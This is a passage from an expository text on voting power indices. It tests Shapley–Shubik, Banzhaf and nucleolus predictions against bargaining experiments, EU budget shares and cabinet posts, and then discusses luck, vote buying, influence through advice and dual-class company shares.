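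Petróczy and Csató use the Shapley–Shubik index for the Council of the European Union because they think that governments' preferences are similar, so support from some countries makes support from others more likely. A reader who thinks that governments decide independently could dispute that assumption. But they also mention that the index can represent an expected share of a fixed prize, and the two interpretations lead to different conclusions. They calculate that a proposal to require the support of 60% of member states with 60% of the population would strongly favour small countries. If the index measures influence, those countries would more often decide whether a law passes, whereas if it measures shares, they could expect more money whenever a fixed fund was divided.

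Anyone who reports a measurement should therefore name the notion and the assumptions as well as the index. A reader who sees only "A's Shapley–Shubik index is 2/3" can't tell which evidence to look for. A reader can check "A has I-power of 2/3 if all members share the same unknown chance of voting yes" against voting records, and "A can expect 80 of the 120 if Shapley's axioms describe the bargaining" against evidence about payments.

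## Checking predicted shares against real payouts

Predicted shares are easiest to compare with actual payments in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the votes, the quota and the prize and sees who receives what. Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005), in *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, ran such an experiment with 160 students at the University of Nottingham. One of the groups they tested was the committee of three, with votes of 3, 2 and 2, a quota of 5 and a prize of 120 points.

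### Free bargaining over 120 points

The students played ten rounds, and their groups and roles changed between rounds. Any member could put a proposal on everyone's screen, replace it later, or mark someone else's proposal as acceptable. They had no other way to communicate. The first proposal with enough votes took effect. Each point was worth 3 or 4 pence. A group that failed to agree within a random time limit of five to ten minutes would have earned nothing, but all 480 games ended in agreement.

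Montero and colleagues compared three committees, using different students for each. In the first, the quota is 5 and A has a veto. The second has the same votes but a quota of 4, so any two members can win and all three are interchangeable. The third keeps the quota at 5 but adds D, a member with 1 vote, to the first committee. A no longer has a veto because B, C and D can win together.

| Committee | Member | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf | Nucleolus | In proportion to votes | Average, all rounds | Average, last four rounds |
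|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has a veto | A | 80 | 72 | 120 | 51 | 80.6 | 91.1 |
| | B and C, each | 20 | 24 | 0 | 34 | 19.7 | 14.4 |
| Any two can win | A | 40 | 40 | 40 | 51 | 46.2 | 47.2 |
| | B and C, each | 40 | 40 | 40 | 34 | 36.9 | 36.4 |
| Four members | A | 50 | 50 | 40 | 45 | 59.7 | 68.9 |
| | B and C, each | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| | D | 10 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 5.6 | 0.9 |

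In the committee with a veto, A's average over all rounds was 80.6, almost exactly the Shapley–Shubik prediction. This is weaker support for the index than it seems, because the average combines early rounds, in which many students shared, with later ones, in which A took much more. In the first round, 17 of the 48 groups in the whole experiment divided the points equally among all their members, but in the last round only 2 did. When A won with a single partner, A took 77 points on average in the first round and 98 in the last. A's earnings levelled off at about 91 in the last four rounds, which is more than either index predicts and well below the nucleolus prediction.

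The indices correctly predicted the direction of change. B and C should do better in the four-member committee than in the committee with a veto, because they can now threaten to win without A. They averaged 25.1 points each in the last four rounds, compared with 14.4 under the veto. More surprisingly, both indices give A more in the four-member committee than in the three-member committee where any two can win, even though D's vote is never any use to A. The nucleolus predicts no change. A averaged 68.9 points in the four-member committee and 47.2 in the three-member one. The differences for A and for B and C were both statistically significant, so adding a member can increase an existing member's share of the same prize. Steven Brams and Paul Affuso had predicted this from the indices in 1976 and called it the paradox of new members.

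Both indices predict the wrong amounts for the four-member committee. They predict 50 points for A, who took 68.9, and 10 for D, who got almost nothing. In the last four rounds, B, C and D won together without A in only 1 of 64 games. The possibility of such a win still seems to have protected B and C, because A took only about 69 points from a coalition with one of them, far less than under the veto.

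In the committee where any two members can win, the most common outcome was for two members to take 60 each. B was in such a pair more than twice as often as C, although the two had identical votes, so no index could have predicted the difference. The order in which the members appeared on the screen may have been enough to cause it.

### The same votes under a fixed procedure

In *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009) had another 160 students bargain in the same three committees, this time under the Baron–Ferejohn procedure, with up to 20 rounds of proposals and a prize that did not shrink.

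With these rules, the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts that A will earn 118 points under the veto, 40 when any two can win and about 45 in the four-member committee. In the last four games, A averaged 78.7, 40.8 and 51.0. The predictions were close except when A had a veto. In that case, the model predicts that B and C will accept as little as 2 points, since they can expect no more by waiting. But they accepted only 8 of the 19 offers of 40 points they received in the last four games.

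The change was again in the predicted direction, but the source of A's gain from the larger committee depended on the bargaining procedure. When students bargained freely, A got a bigger share of each winning coalition's payout than in the committee where any two members could win. Under the fixed procedure, A's share was about the same in both committees, but A joined winning coalitions more often in the larger one. It was in 85% of the smallest possible winning coalitions in the four-member committee, compared with 63% in the committee where any two could win. In the four-member committee, B and C could each win with A alone, but winning without A took three members.

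The table shows how many of the 120 points would have to move between members to turn each prediction into the actual averages. It covers the last four rounds or games of the two experiments.

| Prediction | Veto, free bargaining | Any two, free bargaining | Four members, free bargaining | Veto, fixed procedure | Any two, fixed procedure | Four members, fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
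| Shapley–Shubik | 11 | 7 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Banzhaf | 19 | 7 | 19 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Nucleolus | 29 | 7 | 30 | 41 | 1 | 19 |
| In proportion to votes | 40 | 4 | 24 | 27 | 11 | 7 |

The Shapley–Shubik index is very accurate under the fixed procedure and much less accurate under free bargaining. It uses only the voting rule, so its prediction is the same for both procedures. But A earned more under free bargaining than under the fixed procedure, by 12 points with a veto and by 18 points in the four-member committee. These gaps are larger than some of the differences between the indices' predictions for A.

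The close fit under the fixed procedure is also weak evidence for Shapley's axioms. When A had a veto, A earned about halfway between an equal share of 40 and the 118 the model predicts, because B and C refused small offers. The index predicts 80, which happens to be near that midpoint. People more or less willing to refuse small offers could have left A with a different amount.

### Vote counts that confer no extra power

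Differences in vote counts might also sway members even when they don't affect which coalitions can win. In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that coalition partners divide a prize in proportion to the votes each contributes, an idea now called Gamson's law. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, tested it against the Baron–Ferejohn model. Groups of three divided $30 by majority vote. In some groups each member had 33 votes, and in others two members had 45 and the third had 9. Any two members could win in either case, so every index gives each member a third of the prize. Under Gamson's law, a member with 45 votes who joined one with 9 would take 45/54 of the money, or 83%.

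Nothing like this happened. When all members were equally likely to have their proposals put to the vote, inexperienced participants with 45 votes asked for 53% of the money on average, and those with 9 votes asked for 48%. Among participants who had played before, the figures were 53% and 52%, so the small effect of the extra votes nearly disappeared with experience.

The model predicts that the proposer will keep two thirds and give one third to a single partner. Proposers did take more than their partners, but the difference was much smaller than predicted. Those whose offers succeeded kept only 49% to 55%, depending on the version and their experience. Voters rejected nearly every offer below a third and many slightly above it, so a proposer who asked for two thirds took a considerable risk.

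Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019), in *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, found much the same in groups of five. Differences in votes that gave no real power affected the results at first, but the effects became small or disappeared with experience. Participants learned more slowly when the voting rule was more complex and faster when they had a break. Ministers who have sat on the same council for years have therefore probably learned what their votes are worth. An index is less likely to predict what happens soon after a complicated new rule comes into force.

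### When the members can talk

Most of these experiments allowed no conversation, but Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, let 144 students in Zurich bargain for five minutes in an open chat. In three of the four versions, one player was indispensable, and all three players together could share 100 points. The indispensable player and one partner could share 10, 30 or 90 points without the third player, depending on the version.

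The version with 90 points is close to the committee of three, because the indispensable player can get nearly the whole prize with either partner. The Shapley value, on which the Shapley–Shubik index is based, gives that player 63 points, and the nucleolus gives 90. In practice, the player received about 41 on average. The average was about 34 in the version with 10 points and about 35 in the version with 30. In every version, the most common result was an equal split among all three players.

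The fourth version was a simple voting game in which two players had to agree and the third, a dummy, contributed nothing. Both theories give the dummy nothing, but that player received 20 points on average. Lu and Stancsics conclude that the evidence goes against the axiom that a dummy gets nothing and against linearity, a stronger form of Shapley's additivity axiom. They found moderate support for the axioms that players share out the whole prize and that interchangeable players get equal amounts.

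An older experiment, reported by Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth in 1977, gave the Shapley value more support. Payoffs were close to it in a three-player game much like the committee of three, though the indispensable player earned less when the players could communicate more. Lu and Stancsics think their unrestricted chat helps to explain why their results were more equal. In the first three versions of their game, players also lost at least 10 points by leaving someone out, whereas in the committee of three A and B lose nothing by excluding C. But that loss can't explain the payments to the dummy. People who can talk to one another often seem to find it hard to leave someone with nothing, and an index based on the voting rule can't account for this.

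### Shares of the European Union's budget

Ministers bargaining for their countries may be less generous than students. The best-known test of whether voting power predicts how real money is divided is the European Union's budget. Widgrén (2006), in *Budget Allocation in an Expanding EU*, explains that the budget resembles a fixed prize because it has to balance, its total has a ceiling, and about 80% of spending redistributes money between member states, mostly through farm support and aid to poorer regions. The Council of Ministers decides on spending each year by qualified majority. If every government wants as much money as possible for its own country, each country's share of the budget should equal its Shapley–Shubik index. The rival explanation is that the money goes where it is needed, to countries with a lot of farming or low incomes, as the official policies intend.

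Kauppi and Widgrén (2004) compared the two explanations using budget shares from 1976 to 2001. They attributed at least 60% of spending to voting power and the rest to need. When they allowed for countries that tend to vote together, voting power could explain as much as 90%.

The higher figure deserves less confidence. According to Widgrén, the two economists looked for alliances by dividing the 15 members into two groups in 32,768 ways. For each division, they assumed that a proposal popular with one group would be unpopular with the other, and calculated a modified index. France and Germany were in the same group in 95 of the 100 divisions that fitted the budget best, which is plausible, since the two governments are known to cooperate. But a search through so many possibilities is likely to find some that fit well by chance, and an index chosen for its fit with the budget is no longer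 a priori.

A simpler test avoids this problem. For Kauppi and Widgrén (2007), in *Voting rules and budget allocation in the enlarged EU*, the economists averaged each country's budget share over the periods between enlargements, which gave 46 observations, and fitted the equation

budget share = a + b × Shapley–Shubik index

If voting power alone determined the shares, a would be 0 and b would be 1. The estimate of b was 1.12, which is not significantly different from 1, and adding a separate term for France and Germany lowered it to 1.003. The test is demanding because it checks the amounts as well as the ranking of countries. However, the equation has no measure of need, so anything that gives large countries both more votes and more money will look like an effect of voting power.

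Zaporozhets and colleagues extended the data to 2012, giving 575 observations, and included each country's share of agricultural production and its relative income. They also used statistical methods better suited to shares and to a changing membership. In one of these models, an extra percentage point on the Shapley–Shubik index went with an extra 0.43 points of the budget, compared with only 0.16 for the nucleolus. The nucleolus varies more between countries, which explains part of this gap, but a typical difference in the nucleolus still went with only about half as much money as a typical difference in the Shapley–Shubik index. Need mattered in both cases. They conclude that voting power affects the budget, but less than the earlier work suggested.

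Power and need are hard to separate because both depend on a country's size. Suppose the Union ignored votes and paid the same amount for every citizen. France would still receive far more than Luxembourg, and since France also has the higher index, the index would appear to explain the payments. Controlling for farm output partly corrects for this. But the equations have no separate measure of population, so the index's estimated effect may still include the effect of population.

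The fit of these equations also cannot show which index measures P-power. In the simplest version, the equation with the Shapley–Shubik index accounted for 88% of the variation in budget shares, and the one with the nucleolus for 84%. After Zaporozhets and colleagues allowed for enlargements, the figures were 88% and 87%. The Banzhaf index gave a similar fit, although many of the other variables were then no longer significant. All three indices fit about equally well, even though they predict different payments, because they all give large countries more than small ones.

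A good fit doesn't show that the governments were dividing a prize. A government with more I-power could use it to get farm rules that happen to favour its own farmers, and the money would follow regardless of how other governments voted. The indices fit better than the raw numbers of votes, which suggests that the voting rule had some effect on the budget, but that effect could have come from bargaining over shares or from influence over policy.

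### A forecast that failed

Forecasting is a harder test than fitting an equation to past data. Ten countries joined the EU in May 2004. Most were small or medium-sized and had more voting power than their populations would suggest. Widgrén used the Shapley–Shubik index to estimate that the enlargement would cost the budget €20.1 billion a year. The actual cost in 2005 was €4.0 billion. The model also predicted that Spain would pay in more than it received and that Sweden would receive more than it paid, and both predictions were wrong.

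Widgrén defends the model as a long-run prediction. The older members had set the 2000 to 2006 spending plan before the new ones could vote, and had capped payments at 4% of the recipient's national income. The sums planned for the new members were also rising towards the predicted level. Widgrén and Kauppi, in *The Excess Power Puzzle of the EU Budget*, later supported the idea that governments restrict the budget in advance. They found that France and Spain gained most from these restrictions, while Austria, Finland, Sweden and the new members lost most.

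This explanation of the error is credible, but it weakens the case for using the index, because the governments voting on the 2005 budget were not free to divide much of the money. Calling the prediction long-run doesn't solve this problem unless it also includes a date by which the payments should match it.

### Posts in coalition governments

Ministries are another prize that winners divide. Gamson's law predicts that a party supplying two thirds of a governing coalition's seats will get about two thirds of the ministries. The Baron–Ferejohn model predicts a bonus for the party that forms the government, because that party proposes how to divide them.

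Evidence from real cabinets seems to support Gamson. Eric Browne and Mark Franklin found in 1973 that parties received posts roughly in proportion to their seats. Paul Warwick and James Druckman reached a similar conclusion in 2001, after allowing for some ministries mattering more than others. Researchers have often used these findings as evidence against the bargaining model.

Frechette and colleagues argue that the usual statistical test can support Gamson's law even when it is false. Suppose three parties have 45, 45 and 9 seats, and any two of them can govern. Suppose also that a party's chance of forming the government is proportional to its seats, which is roughly what happens in practice. If the parties behave exactly as the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts, the party that forms the government takes two thirds of the posts and its partner one third, and a large party chooses the small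 one as its partner 90% of the time.

Over many elections, each party gets a third of the posts on average, so the large parties' extra seats bring them no extra posts. But studies of cabinets include only the parties in government. The small party is in government 10 times out of 11, nearly always as the junior partner, and averages 37% of the posts when it governs. Each large party is in government only 6 times out of 11, usually as the party that formed it, and averages 61% when it governs. These studies therefore show large parties getting more posts, and readers may conclude that this is because they have more seats.

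Frechette and colleagues confirmed this with 198 simulated elections, half with equal parties and half with parties of 45, 45 and 9 votes. They regressed each governing party's share of the prize on its share of the coalition's votes and found a strong positive relationship, with a slope of 0.40. The same regression on their laboratory data gave slopes of 0.37 for inexperienced participants and 0.28 for experienced ones. They also tried an equation from the cabinet literature that includes a term for the proposer's bonus, and found no significant bonus even though every simulated proposer had taken twice as much as its partner.

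The simulation shows that the standard test is unreliable, but it doesn't refute Gamson's law for real governments. The relationship between seats and cabinet posts is closer to exact proportionality in real governments than in the simulation. Frechette and colleagues suggest that real bargaining power probably rises with the number of seats in most parliaments, so the two theories often predict similar divisions. Their experiment is good evidence that people can learn to disregard meaningless vote counts when dividing money. But party leaders, unlike the participants, also have to satisfy their own members of parliament.

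The best test would be parliaments where three parties have very different numbers of seats but any two can govern. A researcher would need to record which party had the first chance to form each government, and to count the parties left out as receiving nothing.

### How to run a check

The analyst should first identify what the members are dividing, how large it is, which votes decide its division, and whether an earlier agreement has already committed part of it. If a formula allocates 90% of a fund, only the remaining 10% can test an index of P-power. The index must also be calculated from the voting rule that governed the division. For example, the majority rule for annual budgets would be the wrong rule for money that members allocated by a separate agreement.

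The next step, before looking at the payments, is to calculate predictions from several indices and some simple alternatives, such as equal shares, shares in proportion to votes and shares based on need. An index adds nothing if it predicts the payments no better than counting votes does. The Shapley–Shubik index beat vote counting in two of the three committees under free bargaining and in all three under the fixed procedure.

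The most informative cases are those where the predictions differ, and a change in the voting rule can create such a case without changing the existing members. For example, when Greece joined in 1981, Ireland kept its 3 votes in the Council, but its Shapley–Shubik index fell from 5.7% to 3.0%. Its predicted share in the Baron–Ferejohn model, as calculated by Drouvelis and colleagues, also fell, from 7.1% to 4.0%. For Luxembourg, the predictions differ: its index rose, while its Baron–Ferejohn share fell from 6.3% to 4.0%. Neither country's size changed much at the time, so comparing their receipts before and after would avoid much of the confusion between power and size.

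Drouvelis and colleagues note that Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom all received larger shares of the budget after Greece joined. Ireland's gain contradicts both predictions, but it does not refute either theory by itself, because other policies changed in the same years and the recorded budget may not cover everything the governments were bargaining over. A researcher could look for the same pattern in other enlargements and compare countries whose predicted shares moved in opposite directions.

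The comparison should cover many decisions and include the members who received nothing, because P-power is an average over winning and losing. It should also compare amounts. If an index predicts shares of 50, 30, 30 and 10 and the members receive 69, 25, 25 and 1, the ranking is perfect and the correlation is very high, but the index predicts ten times what the fourth member receives. If members learn as they go, the early and late results need separate averages.

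It helps to decide in advance what would count as failure, because almost any result is compatible with an index that is only supposed to hold in the long run. If the index predicts the wrong amounts but payouts move in the predicted direction when the rule changes, as they did in Nottingham, it can help someone choose between voting rules but not forecast a member's income. If a dummy keeps receiving a substantial share, the members are following some norm or agreement that the voting rule does not contain. If a member's index doubles but its payments stay the same over several budgets, the analyst should stop describing those payments as P-power and find out who set them.

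## Counting people who hold no vote

A construction company hopes that the committee of three will build a bridge. A has 3 votes, B and C have 2 each, and the company has none. A proposal needs 5 votes to pass. Because the company has no vote, its score is zero on both the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index, whether it merely stands to win the contract, has persuaded B to vote yes, or is the only firm that can build the bridge. To find out what the company gains or changes, we need facts that are not in the voting rule.

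### Getting what you want without causing it

In 1980 Brian Barry published the article "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" Lukes and Haglund (2005) set out his definitions in *Power and Luck*. Luck is a person's chance of getting the desired result without trying. Decisiveness is how much trying would add to that chance, so success is luck plus decisiveness. Machover notes that if everyone votes by coin toss, decisiveness is half the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

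| | Success | Luck | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| B and C, each | 5/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| The company, which always wants a yes | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| A resident who always wants a no | 5/8 | 5/8 | 0 |

A's luck is 1/2 because the result would still match A's wishes half the time if a coin toss replaced A's vote. The resident has no vote but succeeds as often as B, because the committee rejects five proposals in eight. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence of influence, especially for people who like things as they are.

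Barry's idea of power is broader than decisiveness. Whether someone is decisive depends on what other people want, whereas a powerful person could prevail against many patterns of opposition. Lukes and Haglund illustrate the difference with Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests are closer to those of the United States, Mexico will get its way more often, but this makes it luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful.

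The political scientist Keith Dowding extended the argument to groups that regularly get what they want because of how society is arranged, which he calls systematic luck. One of his examples is property developers in towns where most residents also want growth. He distinguishes a powerful group from one that is only lucky by whether it can respond when somebody challenges its interests.

Lukes and Haglund object that chance alone cannot explain a regular match between a group's interests and the results. Governments need a healthy economy to win elections, so business owners constrain them by running their businesses, even without lobbying anyone. Part of this disagreement is about the word "luck", since Dowding says systematic luck is closer to fortune than to simple chance. But if a government drops a policy because it expects firms to invest less under it, the firms have affected the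 decision without doing anything. The fact that the construction company never contacted the committee therefore doesn't show that it was merely lucky. A more informative test is whether the committee would have decided differently if the company had wanted the opposite.

Selck and Steunenberg (2004), in *Between Power and Luck*, tried to separate the European Parliament's influence from its luck. They measured how close laws came to what the Parliament wanted, and used several models of lawmaking to judge whether this was due to its own power or to other institutions holding similar positions. They found that the Parliament was rather influential under co-decision, a procedure that requires both its consent and the Council's, but that it was also lucky.

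### What protected Luxembourg

Luxembourg, in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC) from 1958 to 1972, is the textbook example of a dummy, a member with no more voting power than an outsider. Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, points out that it was a dummy only in weighted votes on proposals from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Other weighted votes also required at least four of the six countries to agree. France, Germany and Italy together had the 12 votes needed but were only three countries, so Luxembourg could be the fourth.

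Luxembourg also had a veto over many decisions. According to CVCE (2006), a research centre on European integration, many Council decisions required unanimity until December 1965, when majority voting was due to replace it. CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)* explains that President de Gaulle of France opposed the change, and France boycotted the Council for seven months. Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, chaired the meetings that ended the boycott. He proposed that when a decision threatened a country's vital interests, the members would keep negotiating until they reached a compromise everyone could accept.

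Werner's proposal gave each country a veto with no legal force. A British minister told Parliament in 1974 that it was a "practical understanding" that did not change the treaties (Hansard 1974). A more recent paper, *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, reports evidence against the view that a "veto culture" prevailed in the Council, but it tests the effects of a 1974 summit, held after the period when Luxembourg was a dummy.

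Luxembourg's allies may also have protected it. It had close economic ties with Belgium and the Netherlands, and the three Benelux countries often took common positions. Mayer supposes that they cast their 5 votes together, the way at least two of them preferred. Luxembourg would then be decisive within the bloc half the time, and the bloc would be decisive in the Council with probability 3/8, so Luxembourg's I-power would be 3/16.

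| Rule or assumption | Luxembourg's I-power | Its power to prevent action |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote on a Commission proposal | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted vote that also needs four countries | 1/32 | 1/13 |
| Unanimity | 1/32 | 1 |
| Benelux bloc in a weighted vote on a Commission proposal | 3/16 | 3/10 |

The four-country rule and unanimity give Luxembourg the same I-power, but only unanimity would let it block every proposal it disliked. The Benelux bloc is the most speculative of these protections, because Mayer infers it from the countries' history of cooperation rather than from voting records.

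Whether the bloc would have suited Belgium and the Netherlands depends on which kind of power is measured. Each has an I-power of 3/16 with or without the bloc, so they would lose no influence over a common rule by letting Luxembourg in. But if the Council were dividing a fund of 120, the Shapley–Shubik index would give each of them 18 when voting separately and only 12 in the bloc. Luxembourg's share would rise from 0 to 12, and all of it would come from theirs.

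Luxembourg also received benefits that did not depend on winning votes in the Council. *Past Luxembourg Presidencies 1957-1997*, from the Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the European Union, lists the country as holding the chair in 1960, 1963, 1966, 1969 and 1972. The EEC Treaty also protected Luxembourg's existing economic unions with its neighbours, and the Community grew out of a proposal that the Benelux countries had made in 1955. None of these benefits is P-power, because no winning coalition was sharing out a prize. How much money Luxembourg received is harder to establish. The Shapley–Shubik index and the nucleolus both predict that its share under the 1958 rule would be zero, but the budget figures that Zaporozhets and colleagues use begin in 1976, so they cannot be used to test this prediction.

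### What a vote is worth to an outsider

The construction company could try to change the result by buying a vote. Suppose it would gain £1 million from approval and lose £1 million from rejection. It knows nothing about how the members will vote, so it treats their votes as coin tosses. Felsenthal and Machover show that the most it should pay for a member's vote, in millions of pounds, is that member's Penrose–Banzhaf measure. They credit Peter Morriss with first noticing this.

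| Votes the company secures | Chance that the bridge passes | Increase | Company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/8 | | −£250,000 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/8 | £0 |
| A | 3/4 | 3/8 | £500,000 |
| B and C | 1/2 | 1/8 | £0 |
| A and B | 1 | 5/8 | £1,000,000 |

Securing A's vote raises the chance of approval by 3/8, half of A's measure of 3/4, because A would have voted yes half the time anyway. Approval is worth £2 million more to the company than rejection, so its expected payoff rises by £750,000. Securing B's vote raises the chance by 1/8 and the expected payoff by £250,000.

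A company that wants several votes has to calculate the value of each combination, because it can differ from the sum of the votes' separate values. Once the company has B's vote, C's is worth nothing to it, because A alone then decides whether the bridge passes. A's and B's votes are worth more together than separately, because together they guarantee approval.

The same reasoning covers persuasion. If the company changes one member's probability of voting yes and the others still toss coins, the chance of approval changes by

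member's Penrose–Banzhaf measure × change in the member's probability of voting yes

For example, a presentation that raises B's probability from 1/2 to 3/4 raises the chance of approval by 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. The same presentation to A would raise the chance of approval by 3/16.

These calculations treat the other votes as random. If the company knows that B and C both intend to vote no, A's vote is worth nothing to it, whatever A's measure is. The measure is the value of a vote to a buyer who doesn't know how the others will vote.

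### Promises that cost almost nothing

The value of a vote is a poor guide to what an outsider must pay for it. Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2004) describes three neighbours who own a green space and will decide by majority whether to sell it to a developer. Suppose each would lose 10 from the sale. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus another 10 if that vote is decisive.

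If the other two neighbours vote the same way, the third cannot change the result and gains a penny by voting yes. If they split, a yes vote causes the sale, but the developer makes up the loss. Each neighbour therefore does better by voting yes whatever the others do. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays only three pennies for the decision. The neighbours are worse off by almost 30 in total, even if the developer gains much less than that. Talking beforehand doesn't help unless they can make a binding agreement.

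The scheme works under any majority rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive when the proposal passes, so the outsider has to pay everyone in full. In the committee of three, A has a veto and is in the same position. If each member would lose 10 from the bridge, the company would have to pay A the full 10 but could win over B and C with pennies, leaving most of their losses uncompensated.

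Several of Dal Bó's assumptions favour the outsider. He assumes that members believe the outsider's promises and that the outsider can see how everyone voted. If the ballot is secret, the outsider can reward members only for the overall result, and the developer must pay about 20 to win over the three neighbours, enough to compensate two of them. The price also rises if a political party can punish its members for taking the money. A rule that lets any one member insist on unanimity raises it too, because the developer would then have to pay all three neighbours in full.

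Public voting can protect a committee when members lose something by being seen to vote yes. If each member would lose 30 from constituents' anger and 10 from the decision itself, the outsider has to pay two members about 40 each, or 80 in total. If each member would lose only 2 from constituents' anger, the outsider can pay all three members 2 each, promise each another 10 if their vote is decisive, and succeed for about 6. A secret ballot would be safer in that case.

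Small payments are therefore weak evidence of small influence. Dal Bó cites American data in which interest groups received political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they had spent. The model could explain this ratio, but so could luck, because some groups might have received the same benefits without spending anything. The offers would be better evidence than the payments, particularly any offers that depended on how the other members voted.

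### Influence through advice

Advice can change votes without any payment. In 1982, Hoede and Bakker proposed an index that starts with each person's inclination, yes or no, before the vote. It also takes account of the social structure through which people influence one another (Rusinowska and De Swart 2007). The calculation treats every combination of inclinations as equally likely, works out how each person votes after hearing from the others, and then applies the voting rule. In the index's general form, a person's score is the probability of a yes decision when that person is inclined to yes, minus the probability of a yes decision when they are inclined to no.

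Since the index counts inclinations, it can include someone who has no vote. Suppose B always follows the construction company's advice. The company then scores 1/4, which was B's measure, and B's own inclination no longer matters. If B and C both follow the company, a proposal passes only when A and the company both favour it, so A and the company each score 1/2. If A and B both follow the company, it decides everything and scores 1.

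Most advisers have less control than this. If B follows the company's advice 60% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, the company scores 0.6 × 1/4, or 0.15. The 60% has to be estimated from evidence. Agreement between B and the company is not enough, because B might have reached the same view alone. Useful evidence comes from cases where B leaned one way, the company advised the other, and we can see how B voted.

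The score also combines different routes to the same result, so it would not show whether the company had changed B's mind directly or had persuaded A to do so. To find out, an analyst has to count separately how often each member votes against an earlier inclination after receiving the advice.

General measures of position in a network are less suitable, because many of them ignore the voting rule. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) sorts measures of network power into six families. One family, centrality, uses only the pattern of connections. For example, degree centrality counts a person's direct links, and betweenness centrality counts how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. A company linked only to A has the same degree as a company linked only to B, but its score is 3/4 if A always follows it and 1/4 if B always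 does. A map of connections can help identify possible advisers, but measuring their influence also requires knowing who follows whom and how many votes each follower has.

### When a decision needs someone's cooperation

Now suppose the company has no effect on the vote but is the only firm able to build the bridge. The analyst has to redefine the outcome from "the committee approves the bridge" to "somebody builds it". The company then becomes a player whose consent is necessary, along with that of A and at least one of B and C.

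The company has a swing whenever the committee approves the bridge, so its I-power over the new outcome is 3/8. A can change that outcome only if the company is willing and at least one of B and C votes yes. If the company's choice is a coin toss, the probability of this is also 3/8, and B and C have I-power of 1/8 each. If the company can also bargain for part of a fund of 120, its share under the Shapley–Shubik index is 50, the same as for any new member with a veto.

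These figures assume that nobody can replace the company. If a second firm could also build the bridge and was equally likely to agree, the first company would matter only when the second refused, and its I-power would fall to 3/16. Its Shapley–Shubik share of the fund would fall from 50 to 14, and its nucleolus share from 60 to zero. If a law could compel the company to build the bridge, the company could not refuse and should not be in the game.

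Treating the company's decision as a coin toss can also mislead. It halves the influence that A, B and C had in the original committee, although a firm that wants the work may hardly ever refuse. If the company agrees 90% of the time, A's influence over whether the bridge gets built is 0.9 × 3/4, or 0.675. The company's own influence stays at 3/8, because this figure measures the chance that a refusal would change the outcome, however likely the company is to refuse.

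An analyst can therefore reach almost any conclusion by choosing which players to add and what to let them do. For example, one of Mayer's calculations for Luxembourg uses the position value, an index that applies the Shapley–Shubik method to the links between members and gives each member half the value of its links. Luxembourg scores 0.10 when all six countries can talk to one another. But when all members are linked to one another, every dummy gets a positive score on this index unless one member can decide alone. Luxembourg's score was bound to be positive, so it is not evidence that Luxembourg had influence.

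Felsenthal and Machover favour adding information to a voting game when studying actual power, but they warn that the results of one such method depend crucially on what the analyst builds into it. As a safeguard, the analyst can first write down the evidence that a non-voter's cooperation is necessary, then calculate and report the results with and without that party in the game. If the main finding disappears when a second supplier is added, the analyst should investigate the market for bridge builders rather than refine the index.

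### Telling the three situations apart

The same non-voter may gain from a decision, influence the votes and be needed to carry the decision out, so an analyst should check for each separately. The analyst should first check whether carrying out the decision requires the non-voter's cooperation, because that determines which outcome to measure.

1. **Ask what would happen if the party refused to cooperate after the vote.** The relevant evidence includes other suppliers and their prices, the time it would take to switch, any legal power to compel the party, and what happened after earlier refusals. If the decision would fail, add the party to the game as a player with a veto. If a substitute exists, add the substitute as well.

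2. **Ask whether any member would have voted differently if the party had wanted the opposite result.** Look for members who changed position after an offer or some advice, and compare them with similar members who received neither. Votes on which the party and the member began by disagreeing are the most useful. Members may also have acted on what they expected the party to do, so their private reasons matter even if there was no contact. For one member, multiply the change in the probability of a yes vote by the member's Penrose–Banzhaf measure. For several members, recalculate the chance of approval with all the changes included.

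3. **If the answer to both questions is no, record what the party gained and give its influence as zero.** The gain may be large and may recur for years. The best check is a decision on which the party's interests conflict with those of the members who usually decide. A party that was only lucky will lose, while one that still gets its way probably has some influence that the first two steps missed.

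A party's monetary gains need a separate check because they may count as P-power even if the party changed no votes. If the construction company bargained with A and B over the 120 and could have withheld something they needed, its payment belongs in a calculation of expected shares, but a contract it won in an open tender after the vote does not.

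## Companies where votes and profits are held by different people

A share in a company normally combines a vote at shareholders' meetings with a claim on the profits, but a company can separate the two. Suppose it issues 100 voting shares and 100 non-voting shares, all with the same dividend. Someone who owns 51 of the voting shares wins every majority vote and collects 25.5% of the dividends. Someone who owns all the non-voting shares collects 50% of the dividends but has no influence over any vote.

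Such arrangements have become common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter: 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

Dividends do not count as P-power, because a shareholder who voted against the board receives the same dividend per share as one who voted for it. If a company has a prize for the winning side, it is what the people in control can keep from the other shareholders, for example through inflated salaries or contracts for other firms they own. Economists call these gains private benefits of control. People who take them have good reason to hide them, so economists have looked for evidence of them in the price of votes.

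### What buyers pay for a vote

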